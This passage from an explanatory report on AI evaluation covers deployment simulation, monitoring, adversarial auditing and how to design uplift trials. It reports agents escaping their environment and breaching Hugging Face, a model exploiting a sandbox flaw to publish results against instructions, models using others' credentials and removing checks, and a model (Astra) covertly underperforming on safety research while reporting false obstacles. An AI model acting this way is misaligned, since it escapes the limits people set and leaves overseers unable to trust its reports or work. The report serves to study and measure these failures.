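Deployment simulation estimates what a model will do for ordinary users, not what it could do for someone determined to cause harm. None of the 20 behaviours is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks. The closest is help with violent wrongdoing, for which the forecast rate was exactly right. But that rate counts every case equally, whether the help was trivial or could have led to many deaths.

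Very rare events are unlikely to appear in the sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but there would be about ten such failures in 100 million real conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a failure is rarer than one in ten million would take about 30 million conversations without one. Developers could measure rarer failures by oversampling sensitive conversations and then correcting for it, as Williams and colleagues suggest.

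Oversampling works only if the data include the relevant conversations. Someone planning an attack has good reason to refuse data sharing, which would keep their conversations out of the sample. A serious attacker would also adapt to the new model's answers over many messages, whereas the simulation stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns in early experiments, but they were forecasting common misbehaviour, so that result may not apply to serious attackers.

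New abilities are harder still to forecast from old conversations, because those conversations record what people asked an older model to do. If that model was no use for breaking into a network, few users will have got far enough with it to leave a conversation that a better model could continue into an attack. A larger sample of the same conversations would not solve this.

The method is probably most relevant to the danger of agents ignoring their limits. In the Hugging Face breach and the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, the agents were working for the organisations that tested them, and no outside attacker was involved. Replaying staff sessions could show how often a new agent tries to get round restrictions in everyday work before it is given real access.

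### Monitoring and auditing

In its December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI treats deployment simulation as one of several sources of evidence. They answer different questions:

| Method | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Has a known problem become better or worse? | Problems nobody has written a test for |
| Deployment simulation | How often will a new model misbehave in ordinary use? | Rare events and new kinds of use |
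| Monitoring of real use | What is the model doing now? | Anything the monitors don't recognise |
| Adversarial auditing | Can a particular failure happen at all? | How often it happens |

Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI gave to a limited number of staff. For one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment so that it could publish them there. Earlier models had given up at that point, and the existing tests had not covered this behaviour.

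OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access after improving the model and its safeguards. It says that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. If so, basing tests on real incidents helps the results predict behaviour in deployment, but OpenAI gives no figures showing how much.

A model can already do damage while it is being monitored, so a lot depends on how quickly someone responds. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to other models and then to people. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents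 escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A real escape in September is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew about the Hugging Face incident when it ran the test. The system flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

There is little independent evidence on how well monitoring works in general. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry sources, finds only weak evidence that many approaches work. The evidence is especially weak for generative AI, where vendors often report that customers use a tool instead of formally evaluating how well it works. Safeguards also limit what developers can learn from monitoring. If a classifier blocks a request for help with a pathogen, the developer learns that someone asked but not whether the model could have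 helped.

Adversarial auditing comes closest to testing whether a severe failure is possible, which is the question that matters for catastrophic harm. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for ways of making a model misbehave. The agents change the task, watch what the model does and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a news report on OpenAI's post, notes that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how common a problem is in real use. A search that finds nothing is another argument from failure, with the same weaknesses.

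OpenAI argues that these methods give stronger evidence together than separately. This is true to the extent that they fail for different reasons, but most use AI models to judge behaviour, and those judges often rely on what a model writes in its reasoning. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of a case in which reading the reasoning was not enough. When staff asked Astra to do safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. Its reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

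The researchers using Astra noticed that it was underperforming on safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. One OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and that the model may have found the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, an estimate of Astra's ability based only on its safety work would have been too low.

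## How should an experiment on transfer be designed?

Replaying old conversations can test transfer for everyday misbehaviour, but not for most dangerous capabilities. Evidence on those capabilities mostly comes from comparing separate studies. In biology, for example, the written study and the laboratory trial had different participants and tasks, so researchers had to work out from notebooks where the models' benefit had been lost. A better experiment would measure the same models on the same capability in increasingly realistic settings.

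### One capability at several levels of realism

Choosing and joining pieces of DNA would be a good capability to study, because models gave no apparent benefit on that task in the Active Site trial.

| Task | Who does it | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written by experts | The model alone | – |
| Questions that novices asked in an earlier trial | The model alone | The wording |
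| Choosing the pieces and method on a computer | Novices, with or without the model | A person has to use the advice |
| Making the DNA in a laboratory, from harmless sequences | Novices, with or without the model | The work becomes physical |

A sharp drop in the model's benefit from one row to the next would show where the benefit is lost. A cyber version could start with isolated tasks, then move to a simulated network, the same network defended by a security team, and finally the live network of an organisation that had agreed to take part. Zhang and colleagues covered part of this range in biology by testing both models and people, but they ran all the tests on a computer.

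Researchers can then check whether the cheapest test ranks the models in the same order as the most realistic one, and whether it predicts the size of the effect. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on written questions, and raise novices' success rate in the lab by one, two and three percentage points. Both tests rank the models the same way, so a developer could use the questions to decide which model needs closer testing. But a 20-point gain on the questions corresponds to only one extra point in the lab. A stricter check is to estimate this relationship from existing models and use it to predict the next model's result on the realistic test before running it.

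### How many models and tasks a correlation needs

A correlation based on a handful of models is very weak evidence. The table shows the standard 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.8.

| Number of models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

An experiment needs about ten models to show that some relationship exists if the true correlation is 0.8, and about 30 if it is 0.5. Twenty seems a reasonable minimum for claiming that a cheap test ranks models well.

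These figures assume that the models are independent, which they aren't. Several may be versions of the same system, and newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on two unrelated tests can correlate strongly across a few years of releases. Researchers should check whether the simpler test predicts the realistic result any better than the model's release date does.

Too few tasks will also hide a real relationship. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each task, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with ten tasks and 5 points with 100. Suppose the models' true success rates on the realistic test have a standard deviation of 15 points, and their true correlation with the cheap test is 0.8. Even if the cheap test had no measurement error, using ten realistic tasks would reduce the expected correlation to about 0.55, and using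 100 would reduce it to about 0.76.

The experiment also needs a variety of tasks. On one of the programming tasks that Zhang and colleagues set, novices averaged 0.17 out of 1 without models and 0.78 with them. On the virology design problem, models gave no measurable help. Researchers who used only one task at each level could find excellent transfer or none, depending on which task they chose.

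Tasks that every model passes do not help compare models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer separate models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks they consider relevant to real-world risk. The cheap test should consist mainly of difficult tasks like these.

### Choices in a trial with people

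Realistic tests of uplift need human participants, and each design choice protects against a different mistake. Most of these mistakes concern construct, internal or external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds statistical conclusion validity, which is whether the data are good enough to support a claim about whether an effect exists and how large it is.

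| Choice | Threat it addresses | Kind of validity |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group with realistic alternatives | Crediting the model with help from elsewhere | Internal |
| Recruiting people who resemble those in the threat model | Results that hold only for other kinds of user | External |
| Training everyone to use models | Mistaking inexperienced users for a weak model | External |
| A harmless surrogate task | Treating a written plan as practical skill | Construct |
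| Blinded scoring | Assessors favouring one group | Internal |
| Partial-progress measures | Too few completions to detect an effect | Statistical conclusion |
| Outcomes and forecasts registered in advance | Choosing the outcome or explanation afterwards | Statistical conclusion |

The comparison group should have whatever people would use without the new model. An internet-only group is hard to arrange now that search engines give AI answers. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers in the Active Site trial and banned study outside the laboratory, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI. Excluding those four people did not change the conclusions. Comparing against an internet-only group measures what current models add in total. A developer deciding whether to release one new model might learn more by giving the comparison group the models that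 anyone can already download.

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to decide which of a terrorist's characteristics their participants should share. Drawing on interviews with people who have run uplift studies, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that an AI company's own staff may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that participants who know each other may share answers. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring participants' experience with AI and with the subject, then balancing the groups on both. Hong and colleagues balanced their groups only on whether participants attended in the morning or afternoon, although the groups turned out to be similar in other respects.

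If only the group with models receives training, the training may also teach that group some biology. Hong and colleagues avoided this by training all participants before assigning them to groups. How much training to give depends on the threat model. Four hours may be more than a casual user gets, but it is far less practice than someone could get in the months before an attack.

A harmless surrogate lets people do real laboratory work safely, but the results must then transfer to the dangerous task. The virus in the trial does not cause disease, and success with it predicts success with a dangerous one only if the two are about equally difficult and models help about equally with both. The surrogate might be easier because more people have published instructions for it, or harder for some technical reason. Researchers could try several surrogates. If models helped much more with some than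 with others, none would be a reliable substitute for the dangerous task. Similar benefits would be encouraging, though all the surrogates might differ from the dangerous task in the same way.

Participants know whether they have access to a model, but the people scoring their work don't need to know. In the trial, two couriers who weren't involved in scoring collected samples labelled with codes, and the samples from both groups were mixed before assessment.

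Measuring partial progress helps when few people finish a task. Hong and colleagues registered one milestone for each task, but the milestones came too late to distinguish people who had made a good start from those who had barely begun. Their count of 22 smaller steps distinguished them better. More progress does not necessarily mean more harm, though, because a model could help people with the early steps without enabling any of them to finish.

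Registering a study's plan in advance lets readers see any later changes. Hong and colleagues made two changes before learning who had used models. They replaced their planned statistical test, which works badly with so few successes, and cut the amount of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original, to match what their own staff could produce. Registered forecasts, like those Parry and colleagues collected, also stop people from claiming afterwards that the result was obvious. In an experiment on transfer, forecasters should predict the laboratory results from each model's score on written tests.

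An experiment on transfer should be large, because observing ten people closely can't show whether a written test predicts the size of an effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their Los Alamos pilot that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power at all. They would rather describe in detail how a model changes what people do, because they think regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But developers do make yes-or-no decisions about release. The detail is valuable, as the later analysis of the Active Site notebooks showed, and a large trial can collect it too.

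### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers repeat the Active Site trial and expect 6.6% of people without models to complete the core tasks, as before. They use a two-sided 5% test and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If *p*₁ is the success rate without models, *p*₂ the rate with them and *p̄* the average of the two, the number of people in each group is

***n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

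The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise of 15 percentage points, *p*₂ is 0.216 and *p̄* is 0.141:

*n* = (0.965 + 0.404)² / 0.15² = 83.3, or 84 people per group

For a doubling, *p*₂ is 0.132 and *p̄* is 0.099:

*n* = (0.828 + 0.353)² / 0.066² = 320.2, or 321 people per group

A trial would need 168 people in total to detect the 15-point rise and 642 to detect a doubling. Active Site's trial had 153, so it was almost large enough for the first but had less than a quarter of the people needed for the second. These totals come from an approximate formula, and with so few successes an exact test would need roughly 194 and 700 people.

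Hong and colleagues calculated that 75 participants per group would give 90% power with a one-sided test. The calculation was wrong because their pilot work had made the tasks look much easier than they were.

The same formula gives the numbers for other comparisons. The last column uses the stricter 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about AI's effects.

| Success rates to tell apart | People per group, 5% test | People per group, 0.5% test |
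|---|---|---|
| 6.6% and 21.6% | 84 | 142 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 321 | 544 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 | 72 |
| 21.6% and 30% | 425 | 721 |

An intermediate step that many people reach makes a useful outcome, because a doubling from 30% takes far fewer people to detect than a doubling from 6.6%. A stricter significance threshold protects against false claims that a model helps, but if the number of participants is fixed, it also makes the experiment more likely to miss a real effect. For a dangerous capability, missing a real effect may be the worse error.

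The last row could represent two models that both help, one slightly more than the other. Telling them apart would take 850 people. Nobody is likely to rank 20 models this way, so a practical experiment would test all 20 on the automated tasks and give participants only two or three that are far apart in ability. This could show roughly how gains on the automated tasks translate to the laboratory, but it couldn't confirm the ranking of similar models.

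### METR's five lessons

In February 2026, METR published five lessons from one of the people who ran the Active Site trial:

1. Trials take longer than the time developers usually leave between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers should keep running benchmarks on every model, and researchers should run trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean.
2. The main obstacle is finding good staff, especially people who can run the operations. Money matters less.
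3. Other threat models will need harder trials, including trials with experts, and researchers should start piloting them now.
4. Trials need careful interpretation, because they may overestimate or underestimate effects in the real world.
5. Developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The comparison omits that a developer can rerun a benchmark on each new model, while a trial needs new participants. METR replies that models outgrow most benchmarks within months, which reduces this advantage. Staffing seems to have been a serious constraint, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. The author was also encouraging people to apply for jobs at Active Site, but that doesn't make the account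 of the workload less plausible.

METR says adding another model to a trial is easy once the researchers have recruited participants. That is true if everyone can use all the models, as in the Active Site trial. But comparing the models with one another requires a separate group for each, so every added model raises the cost.

The lack of laboratory trials with experts is probably the most important gap. Such trials would be difficult because experts are scarce, success at original research is hard to define, and the work may be dangerous. Experts would presumably succeed more often without help, so a trial might need fewer of them, but even 84 experts would be hard to recruit for eight weeks.

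### Do models change too fast for trials?

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. One could object that by the time a trial ends, its results describe systems that few people still use.

This objection is strong against using one trial to judge one model, but weaker when the trial is meant to show how benchmark scores relate to performance in the lab. If a 20-point gain on the written questions has corresponded to about the same gain in the lab in several trials, developers can apply that relationship to a new model on the day they finish it. The next trial then tests whether the relationship still holds. The success rate without models should also change more slowly than the models do.

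The relationship may not hold when a model scores well above all those in the trials, or when scores on the cheap test reach their maximum. METR suggests that where decision-makers need constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear. Each new group would need its own comparison group, because the internet also changes. Researchers should also record which model each person used. Participants in the Active Site trial gained access to new models partway through, which kept the trial current but made it less clear what it measured.

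METR limits its proposal to releases the developer can at least partly reverse, such as a hosted model whose safeguards it can tighten later. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the trial would have to come first.

### Reading the logs

A transfer experiment can still mislead if a score at one level reflects something other than the intended capability. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators have to read the record of what an agent was given, what it did at each step and how the grader judged the result. They cite agents that passed cybersecurity exercises by finding the answers in online blogs. In their examples, scores that understate capability are just as common. Installing missing software raised performance on one cyber test by 10%, and AISI found that it had been underestimating models because some refused a task or quietly stopped working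 on it.

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated the method on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, and for tasks that the more capable models failed more often than the less capable ones. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had an expected answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

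The corrected figure may be somewhat too high, because a search that begins with failures will mostly remove tasks that lowered the score. But a team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25, so most of the flaws were probably real.

The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the airline's policy when a customer pressed for an exception, even though the two models had similar scores. Real customers would often press for exceptions, so the scores alone would be a poor guide to how the two models would perform in deployment.

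Reading thousands of logs takes a long time, so researchers increasingly use AI models to do it. In this case, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as flawed, but people agreed about only 23. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing precise rules for what counts as a problem and comparing the AI judge's decisions with people's on logs that weren't used to write the rules. They also recommend checking whether the problem occurs in passed or failed runs. Attempted cheating that appears only in failed runs, for example, can't have inflated the score.

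### What reports should disclose

The standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose for chemical and biological benchmarks covers most of what a reader needs to judge transfer. It asks developers to state:

- the threat model, and which results would rule the capability in or out
- the number and type of tasks, with an example and the grading method
- the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and how evaluators elicited its abilities
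- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score
- who provided the human baseline, and under what conditions
- what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer recorded this in advance
- how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Their standard covers how well a test is reported, so a developer could follow it fully and still describe a poor test. It also gives only preliminary advice on uplift studies.

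Current practice falls well short of this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 published results from all kinds of AI benchmarks. For 96.5% of these, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether two scores differ because of the models or because of how the evaluators ran the tests.

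For trials with people, *Principles and Guidelines* suggests reporting the result in a sentence that names the participants, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the period and the estimated effect. For the Active Site trial, that sentence would say that among novices in the Boston area, access to mid-2025 models as well as the internet changed the completion rate for the three core tasks over eight weeks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points, compared with the internet alone. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −10 to +7. This wording makes it clear that the result is compatible with a doubling of the completion rate but not with a 15-point rise, and that applying it to experts, newer models or a dangerous virus would require further evidence.
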